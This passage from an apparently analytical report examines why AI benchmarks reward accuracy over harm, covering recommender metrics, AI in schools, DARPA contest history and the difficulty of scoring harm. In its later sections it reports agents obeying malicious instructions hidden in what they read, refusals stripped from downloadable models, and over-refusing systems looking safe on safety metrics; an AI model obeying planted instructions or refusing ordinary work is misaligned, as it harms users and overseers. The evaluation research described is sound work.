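| First | 5 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| RMSE | | 0.39 | 1.00 |

System A would win the contest easily, even though it would put the second film at the top of the customer's list and System B would get the order right.

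Earlier in 2006, before the contest began, McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful, and that the narrow focus on accuracy had been "detrimental to the field". This is an early version of the displacement claim, that a popular score holds back other work. They supported it with what they called informal arguments and did not measure the work that went undone.

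The criticism did not change practice quickly. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, two of whom worked at Netflix, called rating error "by far the dominant offline evaluation methodology" in the field. They added that researchers generally agreed it was inadequate, because users see a list of items, not predicted ratings. So ignorance can't explain why recommender researchers kept using the measure for years after they had stopped trusting it.

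*Leveraging Multi-Method Evaluation* (2020) describes a growing range of alternative measures that relate more closely to what users want. Common ones are novelty (whether the user already knew the item), diversity (how much the items on a list differ) and coverage (how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends). This doesn't show how many papers use them. The 2012 preface gives the judgement of people who knew the field well, but it isn't a count of papers like the ones for medical AI and AI-written code.

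Judging recommendations entirely by novelty and diversity would still leave out harm. These measures reward recommendations that are more useful or interesting, and a feed of dieting videos for a teenager with an eating disorder could score well on both. Such harm builds up over months, and no single video causes it. The teenager might have searched for similar videos anyway, and only the platform knows what it showed them. A regulator who wanted reports like those NHTSA collects would first have to define which event a company should report.

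### Learning with AI, and without it

In education, the harm to look for is lost learning, where a student does better work with AI but knows less afterwards. A benchmark that grades an AI tutor's explanations or hints can't detect this, because no student takes part. Even a study with students will miss it if they still have the AI during the final test.

Few studies of AI in schools meet the standard needed to measure its effect. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review drawing on a repository of 1,686 papers, and considered only 52 of them (3 per cent) to provide strong evidence of cause and effect. More papers than that had designs that could test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 were randomised trials or used similar designs. The researchers read 97 papers closely after a language model had done the first screening,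 and 32 passed.

About a quarter of the new papers therefore tried to measure an effect. The number of strong ones rose from 20 in the March 2026 edition of the review to 52 in November. But most of the newer studies took place in universities, and only five of those on students' own AI use were set in American schools.

The results depend on what students use AI for. One study in the review followed American college students who used AI mainly to draft essays. Their essays were better with AI, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without it. In another study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. A researcher who scored only the work students did with AI would have recorded a success in both cases.

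Using AI to explain or practise material has a better but still mixed record. American students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI, but several studies of tutoring tools found no benefit. Design rules that seem to protect learning don't always help. In one experiment, students who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better than those whose chatbot gave hints first.

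Students' opinions are an unreliable substitute for a test. Walker and colleagues cite three studies in which undergraduates reported a better experience or a lighter workload with AI but learned no more than the others. Follow-up is also short. Where gains lasted, researchers had checked between three days and a week later, so there is little evidence of long-term benefit or harm.

One study looked for harm from chatbots without running an experiment, by comparing two kinds of practice problems on an American maths platform. Some were text that a student could easily paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests. Students probably let the chatbot do the practice for them,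 although the data don't show who used one.

### What sets driving apart

Legal reporting requirements are the most obvious difference between driving and the other two fields, but they can't explain everything, since NAVSIM penalises collisions although no law requires it to. One reason is that a program can detect a simulated collision from the positions of two objects, whereas the medical benchmark NOHARM needed panels of physicians to judge harm.

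In driving, a crash is both a safety failure and a failure at the task. Passengers want to arrive, so any serious test of driving ability has to penalise crashing, even if its makers care only about performance. In recommendation, education and programming, harm can occur without lowering the capability score, so someone has to decide to measure it separately. A recommender can keep someone watching while making them miserable, a chatbot can write an excellent essay for a student who learns nothing, and a program can pass every functional test with a security hole in it.

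The law matters more once a system is in use, because a company with poor results has little reason to publish them. Even in driving, companies must report crashes but not mileage, and calculating a crash rate requires both. Waymo has an obvious reason to volunteer its mileage, since the comparison is so favorable. According to an entry in the US government's regulatory agenda, NHTSA intends to choose metrics for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving, which could eventually make such comparisons routine.

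Education may be closer to this position than recommendation is. Schools already test students without AI and keep the results for years, so they have an equivalent of the police crash records. But they don't record whether students used AI while learning the material, or what they used it for. Recording this would give researchers something like NHTSA's 30-second question, though it would not settle cause and effect, since students who rely on AI may differ from those who don't.

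## How did predictive accuracy become the measure of progress in machine learning?

Most of the scores in the earlier sections, from HumanEval to the Netflix Prize, measure how closely a system's output matches a right answer. Researchers adopted this way of measuring progress in the late 1980s, when their main American funder wanted proof that its money was producing results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change through archives, 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and an analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

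### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a result, and other scientists then spend months or years building on it, criticising it or ignoring it. They weigh many values at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much the work explains, without calculating a score or putting anyone in charge of the verdict.

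In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few values in advance and standardises how to measure them, which gives a clear answer quickly. Microbiologists can take years to judge a theory about a bacterium, but doctors need to know soon whether a treatment based on that theory works. Most sciences therefore use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for applications. According to Koch and Peterson, AI is unusual because nearly the whole field came to rely on formal evaluation.

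### Funding without a score

From the 1960s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, gave a few leading AI groups large grants with few conditions. One early official's motto was to fund people, not projects. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how confident speakers seemed and how other grant-holders reacted.

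Early AI researchers couldn't agree on an approach. Some wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, while others wanted to imitate human problem-solving or the structure of the brain. They tested their ideas on puzzles and miniature worlds made of blocks, but success there rarely carried over to harder problems. They also promised too much. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 two prominent researchers asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer.

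John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, did great damage to research on machine translation and speech recognition. The linguist Mark Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, that Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969, Pierce wrote a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything definite from them.

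A wider collapse came in the late 1980s, after companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. These programs had no common sense to fall back on when a rule was missing. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule excluding men.

### DARPA's contests

In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, had only a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to see quickly what it bought. He proposed a contest in which DARPA would define a task, such as transcribing speech, and researchers would build systems to do it. The organisers would test every system on recordings the researchers had not seen and count the words each got right. The winner would get the grant, but everyone would have to share their methods.

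Testing on unseen recordings protected DARPA against systems that worked only on examples their makers had picked. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes an earlier case of this problem. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. When they used this collection to test a method that had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' own tests, it scored 19.6 per cent. One of the researchers, Bill Highleyman, mailed copies of the data to anyone who asked, but warned that it was too incomplete to be a proper standard. One of the method's inventors then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first time anyone had split a dataset this way.

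DARPA formalised this practice. Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987, with a government standards laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as neutral examiner. The two entrants were a system from Carnegie Mellon University that used rules about language and one from the company BBN that used a hidden Markov model, which calculates the most probable sequence of words from patterns in recorded speech. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams entered the following year, and BBN's system won decisively.

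Many researchers disliked the contests, and one said taking part was like being in first grade again. But they joined because money was scarce. Before long, some were testing their own systems every hour.

### From speech to ImageNet

Contests spread to translation, text search and computer vision. In the 1990s researchers at Bell Labs made the MNIST digits from a NIST collection and let anyone working on images use them. Conferences began to hold competitions without DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them.

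Accuracy was the most important value in this period, but not the only one. Researchers often published learning curves, which plot a system's accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Theorists studied how accuracy traded off against simplicity or computing time. Several families of methods were popular at different times, partly because none was far more accurate than the others.

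That changed in 2012 with a contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting many internal values, called parameters. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters where LeNet had about 10,000. Its developers could train a network that large because they used graphics cards, which were made for video games and do many calculations at once.

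AlexNet's victory suggested that researchers could win simply by building a larger network and training it on more data. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes how benchmarks and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) then reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks were very accurate. The networks were also hard to understand, so researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except a benchmark.

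### The case for a single number

Defenders of benchmarks say that benchmarks resolved disputes that discussion had not. Linguists and engineers had disagreed for years about whether statistical methods could handle speech, and two contests largely settled the question. The contests counted correct words, a crude measure that ignored meaning and gave trivial words the same weight as important ones, but both sides could see who had won.

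Shared tasks also helped newcomers. A small team that could never have collected its own recordings got the data, a clear goal and a way to show that its idea worked. Participants had to explain their methods when the results came out, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's slides, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). A losing team could therefore learn from the winner. Liberman adds that steady gains on a fixed test gave officials a reason to keep paying for decades before speech recognition had a major commercial use. Many small improvements eventually made it practical.

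The contests probably don't deserve all the credit for this. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing Wayne and Liberman's history of the programmes, also credits reliable funding over many years, growing collections of data and much faster computers. No one ran a comparable programme with the money and computers but without the contests, so it is hard to tell how much the contests contributed.

The best technical defence of benchmarks is that their rankings of models tend to hold on other data. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that benchmarks broke the statistical rule of keeping test data locked away. Researchers put the data on the internet and tuned their systems against it for years, which should have made the results worthless. Yet the models that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on other image collections. Researchers then built ImageNot,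 a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but uses noisy material from the web and otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

Accuracy on one dataset did not carry over to another, even when the two were similar. Researchers could therefore use a benchmark to find the better of two methods, but not to predict how often either would fail on a particular hospital's patients. This matters more for safety than for research, because deciding whether a system is safe enough to use requires knowing its failure rate, not just how it ranks.

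Hardt also thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models, because a weaker model may score higher if its training included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change which strong model comes first.

### What the score left out

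Critics argue that researchers stopped pursuing goals that didn't improve the score. Koch and Peterson list several, including making models easier for people to understand and reducing the data and electricity they need. Tables showing only accuracy largely replaced learning curves. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest option, because it guaranteed some improvement while a new idea might fail.

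Their count of papers supports part of this argument. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose steeply while those on other methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods lost most of their share of the field. The analysis compares only technical approaches, so it can't show whether research on harm grew or shrank. Searching the same 90,000 papers for terms such as "bias", "injury" and "security" could test that.

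Koch and Peterson link the focus on accuracy to high electricity use, invasions of privacy and biased output, and suggest that smaller datasets or more understandable models would make these harms easier to reduce. That seems likely for electricity and privacy. It is less certain for bias, because a small, simple model trained on a hospital's biased records will also reproduce the bias, though people may notice it sooner.

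More direct evidence comes from a DARPA programme of the early 1990s, in which people asked a computer about flights by voice. *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (1993), by Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, who helped to run the tests, describes their faults. The scoring accepted only answers from the flight database, so if a traveller asked a vague question and the system asked which day they meant, that counted as an error. Hirschman and colleagues wrote that this "actively discourages experimentation" with systems that ask questions, although many practical uses would need such systems.

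The score also did not measure speed, and an answer could count as correct even if the system had misunderstood the question, for example by mistaking "Tuesday" for "Wednesday" when every flight ran daily. Researchers kept working on the qualities the score left out, but this work earned no credit in the contest. At several laboratories, the systems for demonstrations began to differ from those for the benchmark, because users had different needs from the graders.

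Hirschman and colleagues tried to fix this in October 1992 with a test in which people used the systems to plan trips and human judges reviewed the records. The judges could give credit for partly correct answers and sensible questions. Any two judges agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and reviewing a record took only 5 to 15 minutes. But the users varied, some misread their instructions, and each laboratory had tested only its own system, so the results could not be used to rank the systems fairly.

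### Benchmarking as a sport

Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to a sport, in which standard rules let people who never meet compete with each other. In machine learning, the standard rules are that every laboratory uses the same data and metric. Their main example is the Netflix Prize, which attracted more than 50,000 people from 186 countries. Netflix ranked them on a public leaderboard, which some reported refreshing eagerly in the final hours.

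Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms. The company's engineers decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. Netflix had also started streaming films during the contest and could now see what customers watched and when they stopped, so predicting star ratings had become less useful. Neither problem affected the contest score, so competitors had no reason to consider them.

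The case shows that a contest can direct a lot of talent at something its sponsor doesn't need. But competitions don't have to leave safety out. The NAVSIM driving contest penalized collisions harshly and still attracted plenty of teams.

By 2017 some of the people who had fought for measurement were uneasy. Kenneth Church, who had championed statistical methods in the 1980s, complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that the research literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard" with better numbers and less insight. AlphaFold, a recent success of benchmarking, fits both sides of this argument. It far outperformed other systems in a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, and two Google DeepMind scientists shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Koch and Peterson observe that it predicted these shapes without explaining how proteins fold.

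### Why accuracy and not safety?

This history explains why machine learning came to rely on formal evaluation, but not why the field chose to measure accuracy. Koch and Peterson themselves give safety as an example of another value that formal evaluation can measure, and drug trials record injuries as well as cures.

DARPA's aims partly explain why accuracy became the measure. The agency wanted speech recognition and translation that worked, and after Pierce's attacks it wanted protection against exaggerated claims. In a meeting abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), Liberman wrote that the contests began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Officials worried about systems that didn't do what their makers promised, and a test of accuracy exposes that kind of fraud. The systems were also laboratory prototypes that few people relied on. A wrong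 word in a transcript was mostly a failure to do the job, so DARPA had little reason to pay for a separate count of harm.

But DARPA's programmes did not always treat errors equally. In the flight-information tests, the organisers thought that a wrong answer might be worse than no answer, so they counted it double:

weighted error = number of unanswered questions + 2 × number of wrong answers

The penalty can change which system wins. Suppose two systems each face 100 questions, and System B declines to answer when it is unsure.

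| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 80 |
| No answer | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Weighted error (wrong answers count 2) | 30 | 22 |
| Weighted error (wrong answers count 1.25) | 18.75 | 20.5 |

System A has higher accuracy, but System B has lower weighted error. The last row uses a lower penalty for wrong answers, based on an experiment. Users of one system noticed its mistakes before their next question 90 per cent of the time, and lost several turns of conversation in the other 10 per cent. Researchers therefore estimated that a wrong answer was only about 1.25 times as bad as no answer. At that penalty, System A also has the lower weighted error. System B does better only if a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as no answer.

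A major programme in the early years of AI benchmarking used a score that penalised worse errors more heavily, and researchers had tried to measure how much worse those errors were. The harm was only wasted time on an imaginary trip, which is far less serious than a missed cancer.

The organisers could set a penalty because they knew what the system was for. ImageNet is not tied to any particular use, so nobody can say how heavily to penalise a mistake such as confusing two breeds of spaniel. The harm depends on who relies on the answer. Researchers also reuse datasets for new purposes. Orr and Kang cite a finding that more than 70 per cent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from a different domain. A penalty designed for the original purpose might be wrong for the next one, while accuracy can be calculated for any dataset with right answers. This probably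 helped plain accuracy to spread, though it is a weaker justification in medicine or driving, where the use is clear from the start.

Companies later took over much of DARPA's role. Netflix wanted accuracy because it believed that its success depended on predicting what customers would like, and Google and Facebook needed good predictions to sell advertising. A researcher who studied dataset use told AIhub that about 12 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all use in machine learning. With influence over benchmarks this concentrated, a few organisations could in principle make harm part of the standard score, much as DARPA once did with accuracy. But developers now also use benchmarks to sell their models, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the scores they highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

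## Why is harm harder to score than accuracy?

Harm benchmarks might lag behind capability benchmarks even if nobody profited from high capability scores, because harm is harder to measure. An answer to an arithmetic question is right or wrong whoever asks the question. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that nobody can observe harmfulness directly in a model's output, and that there is often no objective answer key for whether a response is unsafe.

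### Context and severity

The same answer can help one person and endanger another. A model capable enough in chemistry to be a good tutor is also capable of helping a poisoner. The right measure also depends on how the model is used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a fairness metric suited to a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one, and gives this as part of the reason the main ranking websites concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

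How much harm a model does also depends on what people ask it. To illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, Yu and colleagues take the share of requests on each subject that the model fails to refuse and multiply it by how common that subject is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their published results don't match the inputs, so the last column below uses corrected values.

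| Subject | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the estimated exposure differs about 800-fold. Even the corrected figures do not show which topic causes the most harm. Someone has to judge how serious the bad answers are, because 11 about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 about sex.

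Li and colleagues found that only 2 of the 40 AI agent benchmarks they catalogued use metrics that weight errors by severity. In the others, sending an unnecessary notification can count the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

Evaluators who grade severity need a rule for when raters disagree, and the rule can change the result. Suppose physicians disagree over whether a mistake is moderate or severe. Wu and colleagues would call it moderate, because they count an error as severe only if the vote is unanimous. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe of two conflicting ratings. With Wu and colleagues' weights (8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe), the same mistake would count three times as much under the second rule.

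### When experts disagree

Experts can agree about whether an answer is correct and still disagree about whether it is harmful. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two graders independently judged 128 medical answers from language models, some of them in Hausa, a West African language. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

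For clinical correctness, kappa was a respectable 0.70. For harm, the graders agreed on 82.8 per cent of answers, but kappa was only 0.22, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 78 per cent.

Nearly all the graders' disagreements were about garbled or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. One grader looked for harmful content and found none, while the other counted a useless reply as harmful because it would leave a person in an emergency without advice. Clearer instructions could have settled this, so the disagreement is a weaker obstacle to scoring harm than the low kappa suggests.

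*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI replies about mental health. Only about 19 per cent of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the replies, compared with 27 per cent across all the qualities they rated. The experts disagreed most about the replies where the stakes were highest. They did so consistently, because they followed different clinical approaches, so adding more experts would not remove that kind of disagreement.

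*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians grading answers for the HealthBench benchmark agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since these faults explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

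Wu and colleagues gave physicians a nine-point scale based on established definitions and told them to consider only medical harm to the patient, ignoring cost. For 95.5 per cent of the options, the physicians' ratings were concordant on whether the action was appropriate. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with a kappa of 0.22, but it suggests that a carefully prepared panel can produce usable harm ratings if someone pays for it.

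### Systems that say no to everything

A system that never answers scores zero for accuracy, but it can look very safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* demonstrates a version of this problem with R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags).

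About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

A program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Switching to balanced accuracy solves the problem, because the program then gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

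This difficulty has known remedies, but fewer than half of the 40 agent benchmarks use one. Li and colleagues found that 12 report safety and usefulness separately, 3 combine them in one score and 1 measures excessive refusal.

*IatroBench* (2026) instead counts withheld medical help as a harm, but scoring that harm still requires judging its severity. The benchmark's automated judges differed on how serious an omission was, which is a more subjective question than whether an answer covered a given point.

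### Tests that could help attackers

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some safety tests private. The answer key to a test of whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent would amount to instructions for making one, whereas publishing the answer key to a mathematics test endangers nobody. Prompts that get around one model's refusals may also work on other models.

It is unclear how much attackers have gained from published tests, and there are ways to limit the risk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes ExploitBench, a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws already found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so the test does not have to reveal new ones.

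Secrecy also matters much less when a benchmark measures harm in ordinary use, because a collection of dosing errors or insecure login pages gives criminals little information they couldn't find in a textbook.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Capability benchmarks can be fairly small. If a system answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Its true accuracy on similar questions is probably between 76.5 and 83.5 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a system that scores 90 per cent.

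Now suppose that a system makes no severe errors in 500 cases. Its true rate of severe errors could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 cases the bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. A hospital that used the system for 100,000 consultations a year could therefore see up to about 600 severe errors without contradicting the perfect test result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits this bound to papers from 1934 and 1983.

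Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the same problem by asking how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model causes harm either at a certain rate or at half that rate. The last column below shows how much the odds shift towards the lower rate after 520 prompts with no harmful response. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

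| Harm rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out | Shift in odds after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 14 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.03 times |

A run on AdvBench with no failures gives good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Collecting 30,000 medical cases would also be extremely expensive. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, so at the same rate 30,000 cases would need about 3.8 million ratings. Rewording existing cases is cheaper but does not solve the problem, because versions of the same case are not independent tests.

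Comparing two systems takes even more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one system has twice the error rate of another, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per system if the rates are 10 and 20 per cent. At rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the number rises to about 23,500 per system.

Evaluators can do better by deliberately looking for failures. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harmful response, when testing for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Such a test helps determine whether a model has a weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it.

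Many harms in applied fields are common enough to measure with a few hundred cases, although rarity is a serious obstacle to measuring catastrophes. The medical models that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and attacks on working programs in BaxBench succeeded about half the time.

### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Safety benchmarks often disagree about which models are safest, which makes their other flaws harder for buyers to accept. Khan and Hadfield-Menell investigated why they disagree. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which consists of the model that judges responses, its instructions, and its threshold. They then collected responses to the prompts from 13 open models and scored every response with all five scorers,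 which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer.

The share of responses labelled unsafe depended heavily on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer labelled 97 per cent of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, because it counted almost any answer as unsafe. The other four scorers labelled between 12 and 45 per cent of responses to the same prompts unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's scorer, which counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details.

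Across the experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), though with only 13 models the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Even the wording of a judge's instructions can matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions on six models. The rankings mostly agreed, but the share of copyright-related responses labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points.

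The very safe and very unsafe models were easy to identify. In every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked, Google's Gemma-2 was among the three safest, and two models with their refusals deliberately removed were among the four least safe. Models in the middle changed rank much more, and one adapted for finance spanned nine positions. The rankings are therefore least useful for choosing between two reasonable models.

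Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for a combined category of hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Many of the disputed responses explained something sensitive, such as how data breaches expose personal information, without giving instructions. Some scorers penalised any real explanation, while others penalised only usable detail.

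Benchmarks for agents disagree even more. Li and colleagues found that four of them agreed no more than expected by chance. Each score below runs from 0 to 1, where higher means less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | AgentDojo (hidden instructions) | InjecAgent (hidden instructions) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to meet a target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
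| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 12 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. These results are compatible because the benchmarks test different behaviour. The results from AgentDojo and InjecAgent are harder to reconcile. Both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, yet GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. InjecAgent's attacks may have become too easy to resist, since ten of the 12 models fell for none of them.

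Even safety benchmarks on the same narrow subject can rank models differently. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ranked five models in a substantially different order from an earlier child-safety benchmark. GPT-5.4 did well on the earlier test by refusing openly harmful requests, but did badly on CAREBench because it missed subtler warning signs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared 26 small models on five sets of safety tests and found that rankings varied less on two of them, partly because those used shorter and simpler prompts.

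When tests disagree this much, it is easy to pick one that gives a favorable result, though capability benchmarks can disagree too, as displacement error and simulated driving did.

### Is a lower hacking score better?

Everyone wants a higher score on most capability benchmarks, but hacking tests are an exception. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. Moonshot presented the lower score as a gain in safety.

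Whether 81 per cent is low depends on what it is compared with. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, so the score more than doubled in one release. The cuts helped, because the score would have risen further without them, but a criminal who switched from the old model to the new one would still be better equipped.

News coverage had treated K3's weakness at hacking as a shortcoming. The Decoder, for example, wrote that K3 trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin" in tests by British and American government institutes. Moonshot AI wants higher scores on the related skill of coding, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, narrowly behind Claude Opus 5.5. Coding and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, so Moonshot was trying to raise its coding score while holding down a hacking score that tends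 to rise with it.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will give that knowledge to someone with terrorist intent. A model that a company runs on its own computers can have both strong hacking ability and reliable refusals, so a buyer should look at both. Refusals offer less protection in a downloadable model because users can remove them, as someone had done with three of the models in the study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell. Ability therefore matters more in downloadable models, and Moonshot's decision to reduce it makes sense.

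### Where difficulty falls short as an explanation

If harms were left out only because they are hard to score, a field's usual rankings would include the harms that are easiest to detect and omit only the hardest.

| Harm | How evaluators detect it | Place in the usual rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in a driving simulation | A program compares positions | Part of NAVSIM's main score |
| Exploitable code | A program attacks the software | Rarely counted |
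| Compliance with harmful requests | Usually a second model judges the answer | Few comparable results at launch |
| Dangerous medical advice | Physicians rate possible actions | Separate from exam scores |
| Gradual harm from recommendations | No agreed event to count | Absent |

Unlike collisions and recommendations, exploitable code does not fit the prediction. CWEval and BaxBench detect it automatically, without a panel of experts, and it is common enough to measure with a few hundred tasks. Early security tests were unreliable, which may explain why coding leaderboards left them out at first. That explanation is weaker now that evaluators can run an attack and see whether it works. Some developers may publish such results in their system cards, but the results rarely affect a model's place on a coding leaderboard.

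Requests for harmful help are less clear-cut because the scorers disagree so much. Stanford HAI still considers refusal and jailbreak tests more uniformly applicable than fairness tests. It finds that developers vary widely in whether and how they report refusal and jailbreak tests.

Some omissions would be easy to fix. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. A developer who finds no failures in 500 cases can calculate in seconds that the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent, and reporting that bound would show readers how little the result rules out.

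Capability can also be difficult to measure, but companies will evidently pay for a difficult measurement when they want the result. They report results from FrontierCode, which measures code quality, and OpenAI organised thousands of reviews by engineers to find faulty coding tasks.

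## What do journals, conferences and citations reward?

Academic researchers usually have no product to sell, but they need papers that conferences accept and colleagues cite. A higher score on a familiar benchmark is one of the easiest results to turn into a paper.

### Why a higher score is easy to publish

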